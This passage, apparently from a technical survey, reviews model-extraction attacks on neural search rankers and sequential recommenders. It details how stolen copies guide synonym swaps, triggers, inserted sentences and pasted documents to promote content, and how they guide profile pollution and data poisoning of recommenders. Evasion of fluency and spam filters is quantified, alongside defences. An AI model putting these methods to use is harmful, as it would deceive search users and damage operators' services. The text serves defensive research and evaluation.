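All the copies were weakest on the Beauty dataset, which records interactions for only 0.02% of possible user–item pairs. To test whether this sparsity was the cause, Yue and colleagues removed users and items with few interactions and repeated the autoregressive attack. As they raised the minimum from five interactions to eight, agreement@10 rose from 0.559 to 0.690 for NARM, from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec, and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec.

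They conclude that rankers trained on denser data are easier to copy. However, removing rare items also shrinks the catalogue, so the same number of histories covers each remaining item more often. The full Beauty catalogue has 54,542 items. With 250,000 places to fill, random histories include each item fewer than five times on average, compared with 19 times for Steam and 293 for MovieLens-1M. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of sparse data from that of a large catalogue, a distinction that matters to an operator with a large catalogue but very active users. Beauty is also the largest catalogue tested here, so it is unclear how well any of these attacks would work against a shop with millions of products.

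Autoregressive histories make the coverage problem worse, because they contain only what the target recommends. Zhao and colleagues counted how many Beauty items had not yet appeared in NARM's lists as the histories grew. With the autoregressive method, almost no new items appeared after about 50 rounds. This probably explains why random histories beat autoregressive ones for NARM on Beauty.

### Guiding the histories with real ones

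*Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) assumes that the attacker has obtained up to 10% of the real histories. The method is therefore not data-free, though the copy never trains directly on the real histories, which the attacker uses only to generate better synthetic ones.

Zhang and Liu cut off each real history at various points and check whether the user's next item was in the target's top 100. If it was, they use the example to help train a sampler, a small attention model that predicts which recommended item a user would choose. A separate module learns when users choose something outside the list. At each step of a synthetic history, this module determines whether the next item comes from the list or is drawn at random from the catalogue. The sampler picks the items that come from the list.

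They also add a repair loss. It compares the copy's current top 100 with the target's, finds items the copy ranks too high or too low, and adjusts their scores relative to the items around the correct position.

With 10% of the real data, Zhang and Liu's method reached an average agreement@10 of 0.643 over the nine combinations of dataset and model, compared with 0.570 in their own run of the autoregressive method. The largest gain was for NARM on Beauty, where agreement was 0.651, compared with 0.410 using autoregressive histories and 0.501 using random ones. With 1% of the real data, the average was still 0.618. The repair loss alone added only about one percentage point on average to the autoregressive method.

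The Beauty result may come more from the random items than from imitating users. The sampler's AUC there was 0.538, where 0.5 is chance, so it had barely learned what users choose. The module that determines when to leave the list scored 0.762. Mixing the two kinds of history in sensible proportions might have produced much of the gain.

### Avoiding popular items and looking for disagreement

In *Sim4Rec*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) improve the histories without any real data. They found that autoregressive histories contained too many popular items and often repeated the same ones, so their method lowers the chance of picking an item each time it is used. An item's weight is 1 if it has not yet appeared, 1/2 if it has appeared once and 1/3 if it has appeared twice, with a different formula for more frequent items. The method halves the weight again if the item is already in the current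 history.

A small recurrent network, the generator, is trained on these histories to produce similar ones. The generator and the copy are then trained against each other: the generator is rewarded for histories on which the copy's and the target's outputs differ, and the copy is trained on those histories to match the target. This is meant to focus queries on histories where the copy does not yet match the target. A store of earlier histories keeps the copy from losing what it has already learned.

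Wang and colleagues also replace the pairwise loss with a listwise one, which treats the target's list as a series of choices. The copy's scores give the probability that the first item is chosen from all the items, then that the second is chosen from those left, and so on down the list. The random items remain among the options at every step. With the scores from the earlier example, these probabilities are about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Their product is 0.032, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 3.45. Training raises the probability of the whole list in its exact order, without fixed margins between neighbours.

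They report most results for a budget of 1,000, so their figures aren't comparable with those for 5,000. If the budget again counts histories, it still means 200,000 lists on MovieLens-1M. These are the agreement@10 figures when the copy and target are the same type of model:

| Target | Random | Autoregressive | Sim4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, MovieLens-1M | 0.568 | 0.689 | 0.710 |
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.332 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
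| NARM, Steam | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.642 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.206 | 0.502 | 0.645 |
| NARM, Beauty | 0.326 | 0.364 | 0.398 |
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.242 |

The method helped most against SASRec, where the older attacks did badly on a small budget. It gained only two to three points against NARM.

Wang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Agreement fell by an average of 14.7 points without the initial training on varied histories, and by 6.5 without the contest between generator and copy. Removing only the penalty on popular items lowered agreement by 6.6 points, so choosing a wider range of items was at least as important as searching for difficult ones.

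### Using a language model as the customer

Zhao and colleagues' LLM4MEA gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the titles of the recommended items and has it pick what a customer with consistent tastes might want next. This works only because the attacker can look up what each item number refers to.

Two modules keep the agent's behaviour steady. The memory compression module shortens long histories by keeping an equal number of items from the beginning and the end and dropping the middle. This saves tokens while preserving the customer's original and latest interests. Once the history reaches a set length, the preference stabilisation module has the language model summarise the customer's tastes, and adds the summary to later prompts so that the agent's choices don't drift.

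Zhao and colleagues also correct two biases. When they showed the agent 100 randomly chosen products, 70% of its picks came from the first 30 positions, so they shuffle the target's list before the agent sees it. The agent can also choose only what the target recommends, so they add random items until they expect to have included 90% of the catalogue.

That correction uses a lot of random data. Seeing 90% of a catalogue by drawing items uniformly takes about 2.3 draws per catalogue item, or roughly 125,600 draws for Beauty. If each history has 50 items, as in Yue and colleagues' work, those draws fill about 2,500 of the 5,000 histories. The draws needed for Steam would fill only about 600.

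The following table gives agreement@10 for 5,000 histories. The last column is for a copy trained on a sample of the target's own training data, limited in size for comparison.

| Target | Random | Autoregressive | Agent without random items | Full LLM4MEA | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, Beauty | 0.626 | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.639 | 0.605 |
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.641 | 0.597 | 0.622 | 0.720 | 0.753 |
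| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 0.701 | 0.244 | 0.286 | 0.674 | 0.705 |
| NARM, Games | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| SASRec, Games | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.632 | 0.712 | 0.750 |
| BERT4Rec, Games | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.635 |
| NARM, Steam | 0.690 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.584 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.774 |

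The full method had the highest average of the data-free attacks, 0.697, and came close to copies trained on real data. For NARM on Beauty, however, random histories scored 0.626, nearly as high as the full method's 0.639, and both beat copies trained on real data. Random histories beat the full method for BERT4Rec on Beauty and Games.

The agent explains only a small part of the improvement. Letting it choose the items raised the average from 0.565 for ordinary autoregressive histories to 0.595, still below the 0.627 for random histories. Adding the random items raised it by another ten points. Zhao and colleagues' comparison doesn't include ordinary autoregressive histories mixed with the same random items, which would need no language model and might achieve most of the same result.

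The tests with leaked data fit this explanation. Giving the attacker short histories from a few real users raised the autoregressive average from 0.565 to 0.651 but left the full LLM4MEA average at 0.695. Real histories and random items seem to fill the same gap in coverage, so an attacker who has already added random items gains little from a leak. This resembles the finding for search rankers, where leaked training data helped the attacker no more than a public substitute did.

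The attack on NARM with Beauty data used 102 million tokens, took under two hours and cost $7.69 when the agent picked five items at a time. Picking one at a time would have cost about $38. These figures cover only the language model. The attacker would also have to obtain the accounts and send the requests, which would probably be the harder part on a live service. Three smaller open models did nearly as well, with agreement between 0.603 and 0.634, but two of them fell below the 0.626 that random histories achieved at no language-model cost.

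### Why figures from different papers don't match

Zhao and colleagues' results for the older methods differ sharply from Yue and colleagues'. Both teams used 5,000 random histories to train a BERT4Rec copy of a BERT4Rec model on Beauty. Yue and colleagues got an agreement@10 of 0.043, and Zhao and colleagues got 0.701. For SASRec on the same data, the figures were 0.213 and 0.641. The autoregressive results for BERT4Rec were much closer, at 0.291 and 0.244.

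The teams must have trained their targets or copies differently, since the accuracy of the targets also varies. The gap is larger than any improvement claimed in the later papers, so a new method should be compared only with baselines from the same paper. An operator also shouldn't take one low agreement figure as evidence that a model resists copying, because the attacker might have lacked only a better training recipe.

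### Learning more from each list

Zhang and colleagues keep the autoregressive histories but change what the copy learns from them. They turn each list into target probabilities by giving the item at position j a value of αʲ⁻¹, where α is between 0 and 1, and applying a softmax so that the values add up to 1. They then train the copy to match these probabilities and to minimise the pairwise loss above.

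The method is based on how attention fades down a list, but in the setting that worked best, the weight falls only gradually. With α at 0.97 and a softmax temperature of 0.5, the first of 100 items gets about 3.3% of the total weight, the tenth 2.1% and the last 0.5%. Agreement was lower with α at 0.7, which concentrates the weight near the top. The method may help because it gives the copy a smooth target for the whole list, whether or not the curve matches human attention.

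Zhang and colleagues' gains over the autoregressive baseline range from one point for NARM on MovieLens-1M to 11 points for BERT4Rec on Steam. Four of the nine baseline rows match Yue and colleagues' published figures exactly, so Zhang and colleagues probably didn't rerun those baselines against their own targets. The BERT4Rec row for Steam differs from Yue and colleagues' only in agreement@10, which is 0.607 instead of 0.667. If 0.607 is a copying error, the true gain for BERT4Rec on Steam is five points.

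ME-MIA, an earlier extraction method that combines two ranking losses, is a better comparison because its figures don't come from Yue and colleagues' paper. The new loss beat ME-MIA in all nine cases, by about three points on average. The largest gain was again for NARM on Beauty, from 0.369 to 0.468. Zhang and colleagues didn't test random histories, which reached 0.511 for the same combination in Yue and colleagues' work. A better loss may therefore not make up for histories that leave out most of the catalogue.

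*BAHSD* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the loss according to how reliable each list seems, judged by how consistent the target's answers are. When the answers are consistent, the copy learns from a probability distribution, as in the previous method. For sparse histories, where the target's predictions are flat and noisy, the copy learns from the order of the items and a contrastive loss, which is less sensitive to errors. Zhou and colleagues report improvements of more than 80% for users with little history, the group that earlier copies served worst.

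### When the attacker doesn't know the model type

In most of these results, the attacker uses the same type of model as the target. Yue and colleagues also tried every pairing of their three models. NARM made the best copy, with an average agreement@10 of 0.597 across the targets, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec. An attacker who knew nothing about the target could reasonably start with NARM.

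In Wang and colleagues' results for Sim4Rec, copies scored lower when their architecture differed from the target's. On MovieLens-1M, with NARM as the target, a NARM copy scored 0.710 and a SASRec copy 0.585. With SASRec as the target, a SASRec copy scored 0.723 and a NARM copy 0.644. Across both targets and all three datasets, using the wrong architecture lowered the score by between 3 and 13 points. Zhao and colleagues also found that matching architectures worked best, and recommend keeping the architecture secret. This gives limited protection, because an attacker can set aside some of the recommendation lists, train several types of copy on the rest, and keep whichever copy best predicts the lists set aside. That takes more computing but few extra queries.

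Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* that the copy's architecture also matters because some models fit the invented data too closely and then generalise badly to real users. They found that graph convolution worked best. It treats users and items as a network and computes each one's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors, so information about one item also affects how the copy represents related ones. Their method, DBGRME, pairs such a copy with a generator of synthetic interactions. Against the recommender LightGCN, it did 17.4% better than earlier attacks that required real data, though some of that advantage may come from LightGCN also using graph convolution.

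An attacker copying a recommender built on a language model can't see its prompt or its weights. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker searches for a substitute prompt, trains the surrogate with it, and again judges the result by how well its lists agree with the target's.

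## Using the copy to raise a document in search results

With a copy, an attacker can score thousands of versions of a document in private before publishing one. The attacker can also calculate the copy's gradients, which show how a small change to each word would affect the score.

A neural ranker represents every word as a list of numbers, its vector. The gradient g for a word is the direction in which moving its vector would raise the score fastest. If the attacker swaps a word with vector e for one with vector e′, the score changes by roughly:

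change ≈ g · (e′ − e)

For example, with vectors of two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a difference of (0.4, −0.5) give an estimate of (0.5 × 0.4) + (−0.2 × −0.5) = 0.30. The attacker can do this calculation for a whole vocabulary at once and shortlist the best words. The estimate holds only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change, so attackers usually run the shortlisted words through the copy before choosing.

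### Swapping words for synonyms

PRADA, the attack by Wu and colleagues, changes words that the document already contains. It works in four steps:

1. It calculates the copy's gradient for every word and selects the words with the largest gradients.
2. It moves the vectors of those words, in three steps, in the direction that would lift the document above the others in the list. The new vectors usually match no real word.
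3. For each word, it looks up synonyms and picks the one whose vector is closest to the moved one.
4. It tries the synonym on the target ranker and keeps it only if the document rises.

In tests on documents ranked between 11th and 100th, 96.7% of full documents and 91.4% of short passages rose at least one place, which was enough to count as a success. The attack changed about 15 words (4.0%) in a document and about six (7.8%) in a passage. In the paper's example, a document moved from 60th to 35th, still far below the results most users look at.

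Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method, which gives an idea of how much the copy contributes. When they replaced the gradient-guided moves in step 2 with random ones, 94.7% of full documents still rose. When they chose the words at random in step 1, 86.1% did. But when they dropped the synonym lists and the check on the target ranker, only 39.6% rose. Most of PRADA's success therefore seems to come from trying reasonable synonyms on the target and keeping those that work. The researchers did not test a version without any help from the copy, so the copy's full contribution is unknown. Making edits slow to test, for example by delaying their effect on rankings, would probably hinder PRADA more than making the copy less accurate.

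PRADA is also poor at moving documents far up the ranking. Chen and colleagues tried it on the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 candidate passages for each of 1,000 queries. It brought one of those 5,000 passages (0.02%) into the top ten.

### Building a trigger word by word

Liu and colleagues leave the passage as it is and put a trigger in front of it. They build the trigger one word at a time. If t is the trigger so far, the method looks for the next word w that maximises:

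s(q, t + w) + λ₁ · log P(t + w) + λ₂ · f(p, t + w)

The first term is the copy's relevance score for the trigger and the query q. The second is the log-probability that a language model gives the trigger, which is higher for fluent text. The third is the probability that the trigger belongs with the passage p, according to a BERT model trained to predict whether one text follows another. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms, and Liu and colleagues set them to 0.1 and 0.8.

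Suppose word A would give the trigger a relevance score of 3.0, a log-probability of −9 and a fit of 0.1, while word B would give 2.2, −3 and 0.9. A's total is 3.0 − 0.9 + 0.08 = 2.18 and B's is 2.2 − 0.3 + 0.72 = 2.62, so the method picks B. Without the two camouflage terms it would have picked A.

The language model first proposes likely next words, and the method uses the copy's gradients to shift those proposals towards words that would help the trigger outrank the query's current top three passages. It then applies the formula to the best proposals and keeps the ten best partial triggers at each step until the triggers are six words long.

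Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 queries, using the five lowest of the top 1,000 passages for each. These are the results with MiniLM as the target:

| Text added at the front | Rose at all | Reached top 100 | Reached top 50 | Reached top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 92.2% | 15.2% | 10.2% | 4.6% |
| Trigger without the fluency term | 97.0% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| Trigger without the fit term | 97.8% | 29.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
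| Trigger without either | 97.6% | 33.4% | 27.8% | 17.2% |
| The query itself | 100% | 89.8% | 81.8% | 68.4% |

The paper's text gives 20.4% as the full method's share in the top 100, but its results table, which is more reliable, gives that figure for the version without the fluency term.

Nearly every passage rose, but few rose far enough for a user to see them. Camouflaging the trigger more than halved the share that reached the top 100, and most of that drop came from making the trigger fit the passage. In one example, the query was about the eruptions of "pavolf", apparently a misspelling of the Alaskan volcano Pavlof, and the passage was about the French and Indian War. The fully camouflaged trigger, "is known as torvolf", raised the passage from 998th to 65th, while a trigger without camouflage raised it to 14th.

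Triggers also lost some of their effect between the copy and the target. The full method brought 25.8% of passages into the top 100 on the MiniLM copy, but 15.2% on MiniLM itself. With BERT-Large, the loss was negligible, from 22.0% to 21.6%. Agreement on ordinary passages was a poor guide to how well the triggers would transfer, since the MiniLM copy agreed more closely with its target than the BERT-Large copy did.

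The best evidence that copying helped comes from the control in the first section, a similar ranker that was never fitted to MiniLM's lists. The control's triggers put 2.4% of passages in the top 50, compared with 10.2% for the copy's. The two rankers were almost equally accurate (MRR@10 of 0.884 for the control and 0.899 for the copy), so ranking accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. Chen and colleagues found a larger gap when they ran the trigger method on bottom-ranked passages. A well-trained copy put 20.1% of them in MiniLM's top 50, while a surrogate trained only on public data put 0.7% there. However, that surrogate was a much weaker ranker than the copy, which may explain some of the gap.

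How well an attacker searches for the trigger can matter as much as the copy. Liu and colleagues also tried HotFlip, an older method that starts with a row of filler words and repeatedly replaces them using the gradient estimate above. Its triggers put no passages in MiniLM's top 100, and only 0.6% in the top 100 of the copy they were designed on. Brittle-BERT uses the same technique, yet in Chen and colleagues' tests it brought 61.5% of bottom-ranked passages into the top ten. They allowed 12 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of six words, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference. If a published attack fails when an operator tries it on their own ranker, that doesn't show the ranker is safe.

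### Inserting a fluent sentence

IDEM, the method by Chen and colleagues, separates the writing from the ranking. It gives BART, a language model that can fill gaps in text, the query, the words "It is known that", a blank and the document. BART fills the blank with a sentence that links the query to the document. The method collects up to 500 such sentences of no more than 12 words each, tries every one in every gap between the document's sentences, and keeps the version with the highest value of:

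α × coherence + (1 − α) × relevance

The coherence score again comes from a model that judges whether one text follows another, and the relevance score comes from the surrogate. The method scales both scores from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 for passages ranked 51st to 100th, but to 0.1 for the bottom five because those passages need a larger boost.

IDEM uses no gradients, so it needs the copy only to run unlimited trials. A three-sentence passage has four places to insert a new sentence, so 500 candidate sentences make 2,000 versions to score. Testing them all on a live search engine would be slow and conspicuous. The attack also works better with more sentences to choose from. With 500, 54.3% of the bottom-ranked passages reached the top ten, compared with 41.4% with 100.

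The choice of surrogate also affected where the sentence went. For passages ranked 51st to 100th, it went at the very beginning 84% of the time with the well-trained copy and 22% of the time with the surrogate trained only on public data. Earlier research had found that transformer rerankers give extra weight to the opening of a text, and the copy seems to have learned this bias from MiniLM.

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *EMPRA*, also insert sentences, but they make them by altering ones the document already has. They convert a sentence into a vector and move it towards an anchor, which can be the query, the top-ranked document or the sentence in that document most like the one they are altering. Each step is:

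new vector = old vector + η · clip(gradient of the similarity to the anchor, −ε, ε)

Here η is the step size, and clip cuts off any part of the gradient larger than ε, so that the sentence keeps some of its original meaning. A second model then turns the vector back into words. It drafts a sentence, converts the draft into a vector, and revises the draft to reduce the distance between that vector and the intended one. The attack tries the resulting sentences in each position and chooses between them by coherence and relevance, as IDEM does.

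The gradient in this formula comes from a general text-similarity model, so the attacker can write the sentences without a copy. To choose between them, the attacker can use any ranker except the target, including a public one. Bigdeli and colleagues report that almost 96% of passages ranked 51st to 100th by MiniLM reached the top ten, as did 65% of those ranked 996th to 1,000th. Chen and colleagues' best figures for IDEM, with a full copy of the same target, were 87.4% and 54.3%.

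Bigdeli and colleagues argue that relying on a copy is a weakness because the attacker has to send many queries to train it, risks detection while doing so, and may have to retrain it whenever the target changes. This fits the earlier finding that IDEM depends on a good copy much less than triggers do. Even with a surrogate trained without querying MiniLM, IDEM brought 29.1% of bottom-ranked passages into the top ten.

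### Getting past the first stage

All these attacks target a reranker, so they work only if the first stage still retrieves the edited document. SentAttack, by Wei and colleagues, targets a dense retriever instead. It takes a document that the system already returns, pastes it onto the document being promoted, then swaps words for synonyms.

To choose what to paste, the attacker uses the copy to convert the returned documents into vectors, groups them by topic and takes the most central document from each of five groups. The attacker makes one version with each of the five, then picks synonyms that minimise:

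λ × (distance from the central document's vector)² + (1 − λ) × (1 − similarity to the query)

With λ set to 0.4, the query gets slightly more weight than the pasted document. The method uses the copy's gradients to find which words matter most and which synonyms would help, and it keeps the three best versions at each step.

Neither half of the attack works as well without the other. These are the shares of full documents that reached the retriever's top ten:

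| Original rank | Pasting only | Synonyms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | 27.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| 201–1,000 | 15.8% | 32.8% | 51.9% |
| Below 1,000 | 4.5% | 15.6% | 34.9% |

The lowest-ranked documents gained the most from combining pasting with synonyms. Pasting brought them close enough to the query for the synonyms to have an effect, whereas synonyms alone were rarely enough for documents that started so far from it.

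Users may still not see a document that reaches the retriever's top results, because a reranker may push it down again. Wei and colleagues passed the retriever's top 100 documents to a reranker. Of the edited documents that had started between 101st and 200th, 13.5% ended up in the top ten. Of those that had started below 1,000th, only 4.9% did, fewer than if the reranker had shuffled the list at random.

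In a sample of documents from all starting ranks, 75.4% of the edited documents reached the retriever's top 100 and 8.2% ended in the reranker's top ten. If the 8.2% is a share of the documents retrieved, about 6% of all the edited documents got through both stages, compared with 36.1% that reached the retriever's top ten. A reranker that works differently from the retriever therefore offers some protection, at least against an attacker who has copied only the retriever.

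### Why not just paste in the query?

The simplest way to make a document look relevant is to put the query at the front of it. This takes almost no effort, needs no copy or gradients, and worked far better than any trigger in the table of trigger results. It put 81.8% of the bottom-ranked passages in MiniLM's top 50, compared with 10.2% for the full trigger. Liu and colleagues expect it to work less well on commercial engines trained on large logs of real searches, but they did not test this.

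Chen and colleagues compared it with more attacks on MiniLM, using a well-trained copy for those that need a surrogate. The first two columns below cover the five lowest-ranked passages. The last two use smaller samples of 100 edited documents per attack for the grammar checker and 32 for the human readers.

| Edit | Reached top ten | Perplexity | Grammarly score | Readers judged it normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
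| None | – | 50.5 | 59 | 69% |
| Query at the front | 47.8% | 67.5 | 49 | 36% |
| PRADA (synonyms) | 0.02% | 154.4 | 22 | 45% |
| Brittle-BERT (tokens) | 61.5% | 152.5 | 41 | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues' trigger | 6.2% | 71.4 | 52 | 55% |
| IDEM (a sentence) | 54.3% | 54.9 | 57 | 64% |

Two attacks beat pasting the query into the document here. Brittle-BERT did so by ignoring how the text reads. IDEM beat the pasted query by a smaller margin, but its text was almost as fluent as the original. With the other two attacks, the only reason to use a copy is to avoid detection, so their value to an attacker depends on how good the operator's filters are.

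### Filtering by fluency

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of the log-probabilities of the words)

A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely words. Strings of odd tokens have high perplexity, so an operator can set a limit and reject or demote anything above it.

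The table suggests that a perplexity limit would catch many of PRADA's and Brittle-BERT's edits, whose average perplexity is about three times that of the untouched passages. It would do little against IDEM, whose text for passages ranked 51st to 100th had a slightly lower perplexity than the originals (36.4 against 37.3). These are averages, and an operator choosing a limit also needs to know how much the perplexities of edited and untouched passages overlap.

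Liu and colleagues checked their triggers for that overlap. Without the camouflage terms, the triggers were clearly separate from real passages. With them, the two groups overlapped so much that a strict limit would have rejected genuine passages and a loose one would have missed many triggers. This comes close to a test against an adaptive attacker, since the fluency term is meant to get past such filters, but the attacker did not know the exact filter. The triggers were written to look fluent to a BERT model, while the test measured perplexity with GPT-2.

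### Filtering for spam

Older spam filters look for stuffing, where a page contains a query's words more often than normal writing would. Liu and colleagues ran one such filter on 50 passages for each kind of edit. It gives each text a spam score based on its word frequencies and flags those that score above a threshold, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter.

| Threshold | Caught: query at the front | Caught: full trigger |
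|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 86% |

The trigger's advantage is large at a setting of 0.20 but small at the stricter setting of 0.10. An operator's ability to use 0.10 depends on how many legitimate pages it would flag, which Liu and colleagues don't report. The number could be high, because pages that answer a question well often repeat its words.

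Wu and colleagues used the same detector on full documents. At a threshold of 0.08, it caught 81.0% of documents stuffed with query words but only 7.1% of PRADA's. At 0.05, it caught 99.4% and 19.2% respectively. They don't report false alarms either. Their 0.08 threshold was stricter than any Liu and colleagues tried, yet it caught a smaller share of stuffed texts than Liu and colleagues' 0.10 threshold did. A threshold that suits short passages may therefore not suit long documents, so operators need to set their own using a sample of pages they know to be honest.

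PRADA gets past the spam filter because it does not deliberately add query words, but its synonyms sharply raise the perplexity of short passages. Pasting in the query raises perplexity only modestly but produces a high spam score. An operator who used both filters would therefore catch more than with either alone. IDEM's sentences are the hardest for a fluency filter to catch, but they often contain the query's keywords, so a spam filter might do better against them.

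The attacker did not adjust the text to the spam detector in either study. The detector's method is public, so a better-informed attacker could run it themselves and discard any text that it flags. At the strictest threshold in the table, 14% of triggers got through. If each new trigger for a passage had an independent 14% chance, an attacker who wrote ten would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, because some passages and queries will be harder to disguise than others, but the filter would still catch less than 86% of triggers once attackers knew about it.

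### Asking people to check

Human reviewers don't clearly do better. In Liu and colleagues' study, three doctoral students judged 70% of passages with full triggers to be normal, compared with 10% of passages with the query at the front. Removing either camouflage term lowered the share judged normal for triggers to 14%.

Chen and colleagues' readers judged only 69% of the untouched passages to be normal, so IDEM's 64% is hard to distinguish from the score for unedited text. A version of IDEM that chose from 100 sentences scored 78%, higher than the originals, but the two readers barely agreed in their judgements of its passages. With 32 passages per method, these differences are too small to rank the subtler attacks.

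The length of the text also matters, because a few odd synonyms are easier to miss in a document of about 1,100 words than in a passage of 58. Wu and colleagues' reviewers judged 85% of PRADA's full documents to be normal, close to the 88% for originals, while Chen and colleagues' readers accepted only 45% of its short passages.

### Training the ranker on attacks

Filters leave the ranker itself as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training tries to change that. The operator generates edited documents, gives them the low relevance of the originals, and retrains the ranker on them along with its normal data. In its general form, the aim is to find the weights that minimise:

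average over documents of (the largest loss that any permitted edit can cause)

The inner step looks for the most damaging edit, and the outer step adjusts the ranker to resist it. Nobody can check every possible edit, so operators use the worst ones their own attack methods find.

Operators have an advantage over outsiders because they can calculate gradients on the real ranker instead of a copy. Liu and colleagues' triggers were more effective on the model they were designed on than on MiniLM, so an operator who attacks their own ranker can often train it on harder examples than an outsider could produce. Liu and colleagues suggest training rankers on their triggers, but leave the experiment to later work.

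The nearest result comes from the study of changing rankers by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. Training the ranker to penalise documents that had risen sharply cut the trigger attack's success from 48.6% to 19.8%. This test was more demanding than those used on the filters, because the attacker kept updating the copy. But an attacker who knew the exact rule might have avoided the penalty by raising each document in smaller steps. The defence would also penalise documents that rise sharply for honest reasons, such as a thorough update.

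How well adversarial training works depends on the training examples. A ranker trained to ignore strings such as "is known as torvolf" may still rank a document higher because of a well-written sentence that links it to the query. The operator needs examples of synonyms, triggers, inserted sentences and pasted documents, and should check that accuracy on ordinary searches hasn't fallen.

### Guarantees against word swaps

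Certified robustness uses a proof instead of testing. For word substitution, the proof shows that replacing up to R of a given document's words with permitted synonyms cannot lift it into the top k for a given query. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to get such a guarantee. The ranker scores many random variants of a document, each with some words replaced by synonyms, and averages the scores. Changing a few words alters the average only slightly, because the original and edited documents share many random variants.

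Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator can prove that swapping one word moves a document's average score by at most 0.05. If a document scores 0.40 and the tenth result scores 0.62, the document needs to gain 0.22 to match it. Four swaps can add at most 0.20, so the document is certified against four swaps. It might also withstand five or more, but the proof doesn't cover them.

PRADA changed about six words in a short passage and 15 in a full document, so a certificate covering four changed words would not have covered its typical edit. Smoothing also takes much more computation, because the ranker has to score each document many times instead of once. Averaging over altered text can make the ranking less accurate.

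A certificate also covers only the edits it defines. A guarantee against synonym substitution does not apply to triggers, inserted sentences or pasted documents, because these add text instead of replacing words. These additions also moved documents furthest in these experiments, while PRADA, the attack that such a certificate would address, brought almost no documents from the bottom of the list into the top ten.

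## Using the copy to promote an item in a recommender

An attacker can raise a document in search results by editing it, but to promote an item in a sequential recommender, the attacker has to change the user histories the recommender works from. Yue and colleagues used their copies to test two ways of doing this, profile pollution and data poisoning.

In profile pollution, the attacker adds items to a real user's history. The change takes effect the next time the target ranker makes a list for that user, without any retraining. The attacker needs write access to the history and has to know what it contains, because the best items to add depend on those already there. Each polluted history changes only that user's recommendations.

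In data poisoning, the attacker creates fake users and gives them histories. These histories have no effect until the operator trains the ranker on them, but they can then change what every user sees. The attacker needs enough fake accounts, but doesn't need access to anyone else's.

### Turning a gradient into an item

As in PRADA's search for synonyms, the attacker uses the copy's gradients to move a vector, then looks for real items close to the result. For profile pollution, Yue and colleagues add one item at a time:

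1. They put the promoted item at the end of the history as a placeholder.
2. They calculate the copy's gradient for the placeholder's vector.
3. They move the vector in the direction that makes the promoted item a likelier next recommendation, and shortlist the ten items whose vectors point most nearly the same way.
4. They try each of the ten in the placeholder's position and keep the one that gives the promoted item the highest score on the copy.

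The move in step 3 is:

v′ = v − ε × sign(g)

Here v is the placeholder's vector and g is the gradient of the copy's loss. The loss falls as the promoted item becomes more likely to be recommended. The sign function keeps only whether each number in g is positive or negative, so every number in v changes by ε, which Yue and colleagues set to 1. With v = (0.8, 0.3) and g = (0.2, −0.1), the new vector is (−0.2, 1.3). An item at (−0.1, 0.9) points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, while an item at (0.9, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.07.

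The whole search runs on the copy, so it sends no queries to the target ranker. The added items can include the promoted item itself, but not twice in a row.

For data poisoning, Yue and colleagues reverse the search by choosing from the items least similar to the moved vector. Each fake history alternates these items with the promoted one, so the retrained ranker should learn that the promoted item can follow almost any item, including unrelated ones.

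### What the two attacks achieved

In the pollution tests, Yue and colleagues added ten items to each history on MovieLens-1M, where histories average 166 items, and two to each on Steam and Beauty, where they average 13 and 9. In the poisoning tests, they added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, or 60 on MovieLens, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Beauty. They promoted 25 items at once to avoid retraining the ranker for each, so each item got only a share of the fake activity.

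They measured success by NDCG@10, counting the promoted item as the only right answer. The score is 1 if the item ranks first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower. Each table cell gives the average score before any attack, after pollution and after poisoning.

| Dataset | Promoted items | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Most popular 20% | 0.202 / 0.987 / 0.205 | 0.217 / 0.981 / 0.351 | 0.201 / 0.968 / 0.213 |
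| | Middle 60% | 0.037 / 0.902 / 0.053 | 0.034 / 0.876 / 0.067 | 0.036 / 0.901 / 0.048 |
| | Least popular 20% | 0.005 / 0.701 / 0.016 | 0.008 / 0.760 / 0.032 | 0.009 / 0.760 / 0.017 |
| Steam | Most popular 20% | 0.313 / 0.850 / 0.347 | 0.327 / 0.745 / 0.352 | 0.311 / 0.714 / 0.324 |
| | Middle 60% | 0.012 / 0.341 / 0.026 | 0.012 / 0.585 / 0.021 | 0.009 / 0.152 / 0.014 |
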